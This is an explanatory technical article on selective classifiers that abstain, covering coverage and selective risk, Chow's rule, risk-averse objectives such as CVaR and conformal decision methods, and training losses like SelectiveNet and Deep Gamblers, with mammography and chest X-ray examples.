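# Risk-averse objectives and selective prediction in neural classifiers

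## Classifiers that can abstain: definitions and background

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "normal" or "suspicious" for a scan. Most neural network classifiers give an answer on every input, even when the answer is little better than a guess. A selective classifier can also abstain, which means that it gives no answer and leaves the input to a person, a slower model or a further test. Researchers also call this approach selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. The aim is to abstain on the inputs that the classifier would have got wrong, and on as few others as possible.

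Breast cancer screening is one example. In the Dutch screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tried giving part of that work to a neural network (Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025). For every exam, the network produced a probability of malignancy and an estimate of how uncertain that probability was. When the uncertainty was low, the network alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam. The researchers set the cut-offs on half of 41,469 past exams and tested the scheme on the other half. In that test, the network decided 38% of exams, and the scheme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for double reading. The area under the network's ROC curve (1 is perfect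 separation of cancers from healthy cases, 0.5 is chance) was 0.96 on the exams it decided and 0.87 on the rest. The study was retrospective, using exams from 2003 to 2018, and Verboom would like to see a prospective trial. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a similar division of labour.

### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

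A selective classifier consists of a classifier f, a confidence score s(x) and a threshold τ. The score should be higher when f(x) is more likely to be right. The system outputs f(x) when s(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. In the mammography scheme, the score is the uncertainty estimate with its sign reversed. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives a slightly broader definition, in which the system can answer a given input with some probability between 0 and 1, but work on neural networks mostly uses the plain threshold.

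Let X be a random input, Y its true label, and ℓ a loss, usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Two quantities then describe the system:

coverage(τ) = P( s(X) ≥ τ )

selective risk(τ) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) · 1{s(X) ≥ τ} ] / coverage(τ)

The factor 1{s(X) ≥ τ} equals 1 on answered inputs and 0 on the rest, so selective risk is the average loss on answered inputs. Raising τ lowers coverage and, if inputs with higher scores tend to have lower loss, lowers selective risk too. Plotting selective risk against coverage as τ varies gives the risk-coverage curve.

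Estimating selective risk requires labelled test data, whereas estimating coverage requires only inputs that were not used in training. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) chose a threshold that gave 75% coverage on the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but coverage on the test images was 64%. They therefore set the threshold on a separate unlabelled sample. For a target coverage c, the threshold τ is the 100(1 − c)th percentile of the scores in that sample.

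### Ten inputs, three errors

Suppose a classifier classifies ten inputs, sorted here from highest score to lowest, and gets those ranked 6, 9 and 10 wrong. Each row shows the result of setting τ to that row's score, so that the system answers that input and all those above it.

| Rank | Score s(x) | Answer f(x) | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
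| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.85 | wrong | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.70 | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The curve does not rise steadily. The error at rank 6 raises selective risk to one in six, and the two correct answers after it lower the risk again. A perfect score would have ranked all three errors last, for a selective risk of 0 up to 70% coverage. Beyond that point even a perfect ranking must include errors, one among eight answers and then two among nine, which matches the table. The misplaced error therefore raises selective risk only at 60% and 70% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define this ideal for any classifier with accuracy a at full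 coverage. The best possible accuracy among answered inputs is 1 when coverage c is at most a, and a/c when c is higher. They measure a real system by its distance from this ideal.

Selective risk cannot be the whole objective, because a system that answers only the input at rank 1 already scores a perfect 0. The usual way out is to constrain one quantity and optimise the other. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, give both standard versions:

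- **Bounded abstention:** minimise selective risk subject to coverage ≥ c.
- **Bounded improvement:** maximise coverage subject to selective risk ≤ r.

A clinic whose radiologists can read only a fifth of the scans faces a bounded-abstention problem with c = 80%. In the table, the solution is to answer eight inputs, at a selective risk of 12.5%. If a regulator instead caps the error rate at 10%, it is a bounded-improvement problem and the system may answer five. Because the curve has bumps, the error rate is lower at 80% coverage than at 60%, so a clinic that requires at least 60% coverage should also answer eight inputs.

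### From character readers to deep networks

The idea of letting a classifier abstain came from machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also by Chow, gives an optimum rule for rejecting characters and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Chow assigned a loss to each kind of outcome and, as El-Yaniv and Wiener point out, assumed that the underlying probability distributions were fully known. Character recognition also produced an early form of the risk-coverage curve. For one of its tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 for every character, ranked the answers by confidence to decide which to reject first, and plotted error rate against rejection rate.

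In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped the assumption of known distributions and asked what a learner can achieve from a finite training sample. They named the subject selective classification and considered only data without label noise. The general theory developed slowly. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the bounded-improvement problem still had a solution only in special cases, even for a known distribution.

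Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) extended selective classification to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They kept the trained network fixed and set the threshold so that selective risk stays below a chosen level with high probability. Most later papers use the score they settled on as a baseline.

### Softmax response

The last layer of a neural classifier with k classes computes k numbers, the logits z₁ to zₖ. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

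pⱼ(x) = exp(zⱼ) / ( exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ) )

The network's answer is the class with the largest pⱼ(x), and the softmax response is that largest value, s(x) = maxⱼ pⱼ(x). It needs no extra computation or retraining. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and treats stable output as a sign of confidence. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two scores gave nearly identical curves of error rate against coverage. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with dropout. Geifman and El-Yaniv said they knew of no rigorous explanation for the success of softmax response.

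It has held up reasonably well since. In 2024, Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 datasets, including methods that train a network specifically to abstain. They found no overall winner, and most differences between methods were not statistically significant. They also describe its obvious weakness, which is that a network may give high values to both its mistakes and its correct answers.

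### Ranking and calibration

A softmax response of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability that the prediction is correct. A score is calibrated if this reading is accurate at every level, that is, if P( f(X) = Y | s(X) = t ) = t for every t. Selective prediction at a given coverage requires only that the score rank inputs the classifier is likely to get right above those it is likely to get wrong.

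The scores on the ten inputs average 0.82, but only 70% of the answers are right, so the classifier is overconfident. Squaring every score lowers the average to 0.70, which removes the overconfidence on average, though full calibration would require scores to match accuracy at each score level. The inputs keep their ranks, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same, as it would under any strictly increasing transformation. However, a fixed threshold of τ = 0.70 now leads the classifier to answer six inputs instead of eight.

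Temperature scaling, the most common fix for overconfidence, can change how inputs rank by confidence. It divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, and the softmax response (the largest softmax probability) depends on every logit, not only the largest. Suppose a classifier with eleven classes sees two images. In image A the top logit leads one rival by 1.5 and the other nine by 10, while in image B it leads all ten rivals by 4. At T = 1 the responses are 0.82 for A and 0.85 for B. At T = 2 they are 0.65 and 0.42, so A now ranks above B. In practice this reordering has little effect. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to three networks on CIFAR-100, calibration improved but the distance from the ideal curve hardly changed. Averaging five separately trained networks did reduce that distance, because averaging adds new information about which inputs are hard.

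The literature review in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) found that papers on calibration usually leave out the risk-coverage curve, and that papers on selective prediction seldom check whether the confidences are numerically accurate.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

One reason a classifier can be wrong about an image is that the image is ambiguous. If a smudged digit is a 4 in 60% of such cases and a 9 in the other 40%, the best possible classifier predicts 4 and errs 40% of the time, however many digits it was trained on. This uncertainty in the data is called aleatoric uncertainty. Rabanser and Papernot quantify it as 1 − max P(Y = y | x), where the maximum is over the classes y. They call it irreducible, though a different input, such as a sharper scan or a second view, may still resolve the ambiguity. In their experiments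 on artificial data and on photographs that human labellers had disagreed about, more label noise meant lower accuracy at a given coverage.

The image may instead be clear but unlike anything in the training set. This uncertainty comes from a lack of data and is called epistemic. Adding similar images to the training set would remove it.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied unfamiliarity without label noise, assuming that the true rule is in a known set of candidate classifiers. Several candidates may fit every training example. Their strategy answers an input only if all of these candidates agree on it, and since the true rule is among them, every answer is correct. It abstains where the training data do not yet determine the label. With finitely many candidates, the share of abstentions shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number m of training examples grows. With infinitely many candidates, the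 strategy can be useless. Even for linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution on which any learner with guaranteed zero error must abstain on every input. No strategy with guaranteed zero error has higher coverage than theirs. Unlike softmax response, it does not threshold a soft score.

Softmax response mixes the two kinds of uncertainty in one number. It tends to be low on the smudged digit, because training on similar digits with conflicting labels pulls the output towards 60/40. On a clear but unfamiliar image, no training example has pulled the output towards any particular value, and the softmax response may well be high.

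### When the data change

Unfamiliar inputs become common when a system meets data that differ from its training data. Such a distribution shift can take several forms.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given inputs, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce images of the same tissue with different contrast. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detector on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and CIFAR-10 networks on artificially corrupted photographs. The systems fell further short of the ideal curve as the inputs moved further from the training data.

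The mix of groups can also change even if nothing changes within each group. In the Dutch study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to receive an uncertain score, so a clinic that sees more of them would send more exams to its radiologists. Error rates can change too. Suppose a system answers 50% of group A with 2% errors and 20% of group B with 10% errors. In a population that is four-fifths A, coverage is 44% and selective risk is 2.7%. If four-fifths are instead from B, coverage falls to 26% and selective risk rises to 6.9%, with the same network and threshold. This is a special case of covariate shift if the input reveals the group. Otherwise, the relation of label to input changes too, because a scan of a given appearance now comes more often from group B.

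Finally, inputs may come from classes that the network never trained on. If a classifier for ten animal species receives a photograph of an eleventh, all ten of its possible labels are wrong. It can avoid an error only by abstaining, regardless of the image quality or the penalties for errors and abstentions.

### What "risk" means

In statistics, the risk of a classifier is its average loss, E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]. For the ten inputs it is 0.30. Selective risk is the same average taken only over the answered inputs. Neither depends on how the losses spread around the average, although spread is what people usually have in mind when they call an investor or a patient risk-averse.

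Suppose two scan readers are each tried on 100 patients. One causes 1 unit of harm to every patient, while the other causes 100 units to one patient and none to the rest. Both average 1 unit of harm per patient, but a risk-averse hospital prefers the first reader, and would still prefer it if that reader caused slightly more harm, say 1.1 units per patient. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is one way to quantify that preference. At level α, it is the average loss over the worst share α of cases. At the 1% level, CVaR is 1 for the first reader and 100 for the second. For the ten inputs at full coverage, CVaR is 0.6 at the 50% level, because the worst five inputs include all three errors, and 1 at levels of 30% or below.

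A low selective risk is therefore not evidence of risk aversion in this sense. Raising τ from 0.55 to 0.90 lowers the error rate among answered inputs from 30% to 0%, but a hospital that considers only average loss would make the same change if a wrong answer were sufficiently worse than a referral.

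## What risk aversion means when the choice is to answer or abstain

How sure a classifier should be before it answers depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Let p be the probability that its answer on a given input is correct. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. The expected reward of answering is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−4) = 5p − 4

This is at least 0 when p ≥ 0.8. A system that maximises average reward therefore abstains whenever p is below 0.8, without any aversion to risk.

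### Chow's rule

The calculation is an instance of Chow's rule, which papers usually state with losses of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for abstaining. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − p, so it is best to answer when p ≥ 1 − c. The rewards above are the same problem with c = 0.2, since (1 − reward)/5 converts +1, 0 and −4 into losses of 0, 0.2 and 1.

To apply the rule, a system only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on. At c = 0.2, it doesn't matter whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. The cost can also vary from input to input, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x).

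The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that knowing these probabilities exactly is impossible in practice. In the ten-input example from the previous section, a threshold of 0.8 lets the classifier answer seven inputs. If its scores were true probabilities, the expected total reward would be 3.9, but it gets six right and one wrong, for a total of 2. Answering only the five highest-scoring inputs would have earned 5. A stricter threshold would have helped here simply because the classifier is overconfident.

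### Concave utility

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, under which each further unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. One common choice is u(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion. With a = 0.5, a correct answer has utility −0.607, abstaining −1 and a wrong answer −7.389. Answering is the better choice when

p · (−0.607) + (1 − p) · (−7.389) ≥ −1

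or p ≥ 6.389/6.783 ≈ 0.94.

A risk-neutral system with a larger penalty for errors would behave the same way. Relative to abstaining, a correct answer raises utility by 0.393 and a wrong one lowers it by 6.389, which is 16.2 times as much. A risk-neutral system that earns +1 for a correct answer and −16.2 for a wrong one has a threshold of 16.2/17.2, or 0.94, the same as the risk-averse system's. As long as the three outcomes stay fixed, the threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody can tell from a record of answers and abstentions whether a system is risk-averse or just faces a heavier penalty.

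A risk-neutral system with a larger penalty and a system with a concave utility can have different thresholds when the stakes vary. Suppose two scans share a fault, so that the classifier is either right on both or wrong on both, and it must answer both or neither. The stakes are then +2 and −8. The risk-neutral system keeps its threshold of 0.94, because doubling both its reward and its penalty leaves their ratio unchanged. With the concave exponential utility, the threshold rises from 0.94 to 0.988. If the errors were independent and the system could decide each scan separately, the same utility would give a threshold of 0.94 for each.

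### Tail risk on a single input

CVaR, the average loss over the worst share α of cases, also raises the threshold. Take a loss of 1 for an error and c for abstaining. If the classifier answers, it errs with probability 1 − p. When 1 − p is no larger than α, the worst share α contains all of that error probability, and the average loss within it is (1 − p)/α. Abstaining costs c in every case, so its CVaR is c. Answering is therefore at least as good when (1 − p)/α ≤ c, which gives

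p ≥ 1 − αc

For c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 at α = 1 (where CVaR is the ordinary average), 0.9 at α = 0.5, and 0.98 at α = 0.1. A risk-neutral system would use the same thresholds if the penalty for abstaining were αc instead of c.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that CVaR also equals the worst average over all distributions that make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as under the original distribution. At α = 0.5, an error probability of 5% can grow to 10%, but an error probability of zero stays at zero however small α is.

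The threshold 1 − αc applies when each input has its own CVaR. CVaR over a whole population does not split into separate problems for each input, as Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. Minimising it can therefore lead to different decisions. Suppose that p = 1 for half of the inputs and p = 0.85 for the other half, with c = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The per-input threshold is 0.9, so the system abstains on the uncertain half, and the average loss in the worst half of cases is 0.2. If the system answers everything, it makes errors in 7.5% of cases, and the average loss in the worst half is only 0.15. A system that minimises population CVaR would therefore answer the uncertain half too. Population CVaR is also the version used as a training loss, which a later section covers.

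### When p itself is in doubt

Both calculations so far start from a single value of p. Suppose instead that three models fit the training data about equally well but assign different probabilities to the same answer being correct: 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. The average is about 0.85, so a system that applies Chow's rule to the average answers. But if p is 0.60, the expected reward for answering is 5 × 0.60 − 4 = −1. A system that plans for the lowest plausible p therefore abstains here, and answers only when that value is at least 0.8.

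A set of plausible probability distributions is called a credal set, and choosing the action with the best worst-case average over it is called Γ-maximin. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) lists two other policies for the same set. Maximality rules out an action only if some other action is better under every distribution in the set, and E-admissibility keeps any action that is best under at least one. In the example, answering is best at 0.99 and abstaining is best at 0.60, so both policies allow either action. A wide range of plausible values forces abstention only when combined with a pessimistic policy such as Γ-maximin.

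Löhr and colleagues build such sets from relative likelihood, keeping every distribution that fits the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Suppose a classifier has been right on all five earlier inputs of some kind. The best-fitting value of p, the probability that it is right, is 1. If the set includes every p whose likelihood, p⁵, is at least 5% of the maximum, it extends down to 0.55, and the pessimistic system abstains. With an unbroken record of correct answers, the system starts answering after 14 inputs, and after 100 the lower end of the set is 0.97.

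*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes basing abstention only on epistemic uncertainty. The system incurs a fixed loss if it abstains. If it answers, its loss is its regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true distribution. On the smudged digit from the previous section, a system that has learned the true 60/40 odds has no regret, so it answers 4, whereas Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 abstains.

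### Value at risk and prediction sets

Value at risk, another measure from finance, is the largest utility that an action attains with probability at least 1 − α. With rewards of +1, −4 and 0, answering has a value at risk of +1 if p ≥ 1 − α and −4 otherwise, while abstaining always has 0. The system therefore answers when p ≥ 1 − α, which is 0.95 for α = 0.05. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so it would be the same if the reward for a wrong answer were −4,000. At α = 0.3 the threshold is 0.7, lower than in Chow's rule, so optimising value at risk can also make a system less cautious.

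Applied input by input, this rule requires the true label probabilities for every input, which no finite sample can provide. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, therefore require the guarantee only on average over inputs. Their system chooses an action a(x) and a guaranteed utility ν(x) for each input. It makes the average of ν(x) as large as possible, subject to

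P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

They prove that a system with this goal can do equally well using only prediction sets with an inclusion rate of 1 − α, provided that the sets are well chosen. Simeone gives a short proof for a single input. For any action, let V be its value at risk. The labels for which the action's utility is at least V form a set that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, and the worst utility within that set is at least V. Conversely, if a set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α and the action's worst utility within it is m, then the action achieves at least m with probability at least 1 − α, so V is at least m. The value at risk is therefore the action's highest worst-case utility among all such sets.

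The matching policy is max-min, which chooses the action whose worst utility over the labels in the set is highest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, no policy based only on the sets and their average inclusion rate has a better guarantee. Under max-min, a selective classifier answers exactly when the set contains a single label. If the set is {4}, answering "4" has a worst case of +1, so the classifier answers. If the set is {4, 9}, either answer has a worst case of −4, so it abstains.

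### Risk-Averse Calibration

Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), the algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues, takes any trained model that outputs label probabilities, along with labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. It works as follows:

1. For an input x and an inclusion rate t, it uses the model's probabilities to find the utility that each action attains with probability at least t. The highest of these is θ(x, t).
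2. It chooses t for that input by maximising θ(x, t) + βt. The number β is the same for all inputs and sets the price of a higher inclusion rate, so the rate can be high where it costs little utility and low where it costs a lot.
3. The prediction set consists of the labels for which the chosen action's utility is at least θ(x, t).
4. To set β for a new input, RAC tries each possible label in turn. It adds the input with that label to the calibration examples and finds the smallest β at which a share of at least 1 − α have their label in their set. The trial label enters the final set if it is in the input's own set at that β.
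5. The system applies max-min to the final set.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the utility that RAC can guarantee is then lower. The guarantee does require the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A distribution shift breaks that assumption.

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays from four categories, with the following utilities for each action:

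| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

With these numbers, max-min chooses additional testing for every set of two or more labels, so testing serves as the abstain option. The main comparison system, which calibrates the model's probabilities and then maximises expected utility, chose no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. RAC with α = 0.02 reduced this to below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. RAC also achieved higher average utility than three other ways of building prediction sets.

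Part of the gap comes from the utilities, which Kiyani and colleagues drew up with AI assistance. For a patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19 and a 60% chance of being healthy, taking no action has an expected utility of 6 and additional testing has 5.6, so a system that maximises expected utility is right, under these utilities, to take no action. A heavier penalty for missed infections would have made the system more careful without any risk aversion.

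Their second experiment, on film ratings, is closer to a simple choice between answering and abstaining. Recommending a film that the user would rate y earns y − 3, and not recommending it earns 0. With α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films rated 1 or 2 than the expected-utility system did, but its average utility was 15% lower.

### Errors outside the set

RAC limits how often the outcome is worse than guaranteed. It does not limit how much worse, a point that Simeone makes about value at risk in general. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, instead minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution that gives the set a probability of at least 1 − α. For an action whose largest loss is ℓ_in within the set and ℓ_out outside it, this worst expected loss is

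ℓ_in + α · max(0, ℓ_out − ℓ_in)

Suppose the set contains one label and α = 0.05. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −4 for an error, the worst expected reward of answering is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so this rule answers, as max-min does. If the reward for an error is −40 instead, the worst expected reward is 0.95 − 2 = −1.05, so the rule abstains. Max-min still answers because it ignores labels outside the set.

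Wang and Dobriban combined the rule with their own construction of prediction sets and compared the result with RAC on the chest X-rays. With the original utilities converted to losses, their method made fewer of the worst mistakes than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. They then multiplied the losses for severe mismatches by ten. RAC's average loss rose sharply at larger values of α, while their method kept a stable average loss and almost eliminated the worst mistakes. Their theory assumes that the inclusion rate holds for every input, but the sets in the experiments guarantee it only on average, so the support for the method in practice is empirical.

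*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) presents a CVaR counterpart of RAC. RAC minimises the largest loss inside the set, while this method minimises the average excess loss outside it.

Averaging the guarantee over all inputs causes a separate problem for selective classifiers, because an abstention always delivers exactly its guaranteed utility and so counts as a success. With α = 0.05 and a coverage of 20%, all the failures could fall on answered inputs, for a selective risk of 25%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by requiring the guarantee to hold separately for each action. In its X-ray experiment at α = 0.05, only the new method met that standard for every action. RAC never chose quarantine, whereas the new method chose it for 2.72%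 of the X-rays. The new method also made fewer critical errors, but its guaranteed utility was slightly lower.

Both methods produced large sets, averaging 3.25 of the four possible labels for RAC and 3.37 for the new method. If the utilities were those in the table above, RAC must have sent at least three-quarters of the X-rays for additional testing.

### Does risk aversion produce caution?

Risk aversion may seem to imply that a system will abstain on unfamiliar inputs. A risk-averse system prefers a sure outcome to a gamble, and on this view abstaining is a sure outcome, while answering an unfamiliar input is a gamble.

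Abstaining can have an uncertain outcome. Simeone notes that one can value it by how well the person or model that takes over performs. Suppose a referred scan goes to a reader who is right 70% of the time, with the same scores of +1 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one. Answering and abstaining are then gambles between the same two outcomes, so any system that prefers +1 to −4 should choose whichever is more likely to score +1. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 0.7, whether the system is risk-neutral or risk-averse with any concave utility function.

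The larger difficulty is that these objectives rely on the model's own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the model wrongly outputs p = 0.99 for an unfamiliar input. With the concave utility above, answering has an expected utility of −0.67, compared with −1 for abstaining. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of answering is 0.02, compared with 0.2 for abstaining. Both systems answer, and so does one that optimises value at risk at α = 0.05. The first two would abstain with a above about 1.05 in the utility function or α below 0.05 for CVaR, but they would then also abstain on every familiar input with p up to 0.99. Concave utility and per-input CVaR only move the threshold on an existing score. They do not change the ranking of inputs or the risk-coverage curve, so they cannot make the system abstain on the unfamiliar input alone.

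Löhr and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated car planning a route from a fixed set of past observations. The short route crosses three hazardous cells and is better on average than a safe detour, but it ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. An agent that minimised CVaR using its best estimate of the crash probability took the short route whenever its data contained no crash, because its estimate was then zero and there was no bad tail to avoid. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about one time in ten, and five observations of a cell will include no crash 59% of the time. A second agent minimised CVaR over all plausible crash probabilities and never crashed, however few observations it had.

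Pessimism over a set of plausible values has the same weakness, because the system still answers if every value in the set is close to 0.99. The set has to widen on unfamiliar inputs, and often it does not. When Löhr and colleagues corrupted images of blood cells, existing methods widened their sets only slightly, although accuracy fell considerably. Their own method, which compares each input with the training examples, widened its sets much more. A later section covers whether the members of an ensemble disagree enough on unfamiliar inputs.

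A system can also be cautious without being risk-averse. If the three models in the earlier example gave 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20, their average would be 0.71, and even a risk-neutral system would abstain. In the driving test, risk aversion matters most once the agent has plenty of data. By then the crash probability is well established and the short route is better on average, but the CVaR objective keeps the car on the detour.

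## Loss functions that train a network to abstain

A system needs a different score or a different network to rank inputs better, since moving the threshold leaves the ranking unchanged. Training with a loss that includes abstention could in principle provide both. SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training introduced such losses in 2019 and 2020, and each adds an output for abstaining to the network. Later comparisons tested whether that output ranks inputs better than softmax response.

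### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv motivate SelectiveNet with the example of an exam where students choose five of ten questions, each on a different course topic. Alice studies only the five easiest topics and Bob studies all ten, so Alice probably gets the better mark. Similarly, a network that will classify only 80% of its inputs may do better on those if it doesn't also have to learn the hardest 20%.

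SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output heads. The prediction head outputs class probabilities. The selection head outputs a single number g(x) between 0 and 1, which serves as the confidence score. An auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training. For n training examples with losses ℓᵢ, let φ be the average of g(xᵢ), a soft version of coverage. The loss for a target coverage c is

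( ℓ₁g(x₁) + … + ℓₙg(xₙ) ) / (nφ) + λ · max(0, c − φ)²

The SelectiveNet loss is the selective risk, computed with soft selection, plus a penalty for coverage below the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set the penalty's weight, λ, to 32, and gave this loss and the auxiliary head's ordinary average loss equal weight.

Differentiating with respect to g(xᵢ) shows how the selection head learns. While coverage is below the target, training raises g on examples whose loss is below

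r + 2λφ(c − φ)

and lowers it on the rest, where r is the current selective risk. With c = 0.8, a shortfall of one percentage point raises this cut-off by about 0.5, which brings more examples back in. Once coverage reaches the target, the cut-off is r itself.

Examples with a low g also have little weight in training the prediction head, so the network specialises in the other examples. The auxiliary head limits this by training the shared body on every example at full weight. Without it, according to Geifman and El-Yaniv, the network would focus on part of the training set before learning useful features, and would overfit to the wrong part.

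The penalty controls coverage only roughly. A network trained with a coverage target of 70% answered 77% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so the threshold still needs adjusting on separate data. Changing the target also requires training a new network.

Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* that SelectiveNet never abstains during training. Because g is a number between 0 and 1, it only gives some examples less weight. Their version makes a random yes-or-no choice for each example and uses a smooth approximation to compute gradients. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy at 90% coverage from SelectiveNet's 88.7% to 89.8%, but at 60% and 50% coverage the two performed about equally well.

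### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as betting on a horse race. A gambler with one unit of money bets b₁ to bₖ on k horses, one for each class, and holds back a reserve r. The winning bet pays o times the stake, and the gambler loses the others. If the true class is y, the gambler ends with o·b_y + r, and training minimises the average of

−log( o·b_y + r )

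The network needs only one extra output. A softmax over all k + 1 outputs gives the bets on the k classes and the reserve r, which sum to 1. After training, the predicted class is the one with the largest bet. The confidence score is 1 − r, and a single network can be used at any coverage by changing the threshold on this score.

The payoff o has to lie between 1 and k. If o is below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the gambler should hold everything back. If o is above k, the gambler has no reason to hold anything back, because equal bets on all k horses make a sure profit.

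Log wealth is a concave utility, so the gambler is risk-averse. Suppose the top class has probability 0.9 and o = 2.6, the value used for the best single network of Liu and colleagues on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. A risk-neutral gambler bets everything on the top class, for an average wealth of 0.9 × 2.6 = 2.34, but loses everything one time in ten. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a gambler who maximises average log wealth always keeps some money in reserve. The best reserve is 0.16, which lowers average wealth to 2.12 but leaves the gambler with 0.16 after a loss.

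### What the optimal reserve measures

Suppose that only the top class, with probability p, is worth a bet. The gambler bets 1 − r on it and chooses r to maximise

p · log( o(1 − r) + r ) + (1 − p) · log r

Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = (1 − p) / (1 − 1/o)

At o = 2.6, the reserve is about 0.16 for p = 0.9 and 0.81 for p = 0.5. It reaches 1 once p falls to 1/o, about 0.38. A risk-neutral gambler stops betting at the same point, so the logarithm affects only how much the gambler holds in reserve when p is above 1/o.

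In this case, the optimal reserve depends only on the top probability, p. It falls steadily as p rises from 1/o to 1, so thresholding the reserve gives the same risk-coverage curve as thresholding p. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best reserve for given probabilities can be calculated without training. Any gain in ranking must therefore come from what the network learns during training.

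If a second class is also worth a bet, ranking inputs by the reserve can work less well than ranking them by the top probability. With o = 2.6, this happens when the second class has more than 62.5% of the probability that the top class leaves over. For the smudged digit from earlier, with its 60/40 odds, a gambler who bets 0.6 on 4 and 0.4 on 9 ends with 1.56 or 1.04, a profit either way, so the optimal reserve is zero. The smudged digit then gets the same rank as a perfectly clear one, although the answer "4" is wrong 40% of the time. The optimal reserve is also zero for any other input whose probability is split between only two classes, as long as o is above 2.

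Trained networks can depart from this ideal, but the calculation is a reason to prefer low payoffs. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that lowering the payoff o led to better rejection but more variable results. When o was below 6.3, the network sometimes ended up abstaining on everything, and they had to train it with the usual cross-entropy loss for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data). This is probably because an untrained network with ten classes can give the right one a probability of only about 0.1, which is below 1/o for any o under 10, so abstaining on everything is the best initial strategy.

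### The original results

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers both appeared to beat softmax response in 2019. The table shows the percentage of answered CIFAR-10 test images that were misclassified. Liu and colleagues took the first two columns from the SelectiveNet paper and used the same type of network.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers (o = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
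| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
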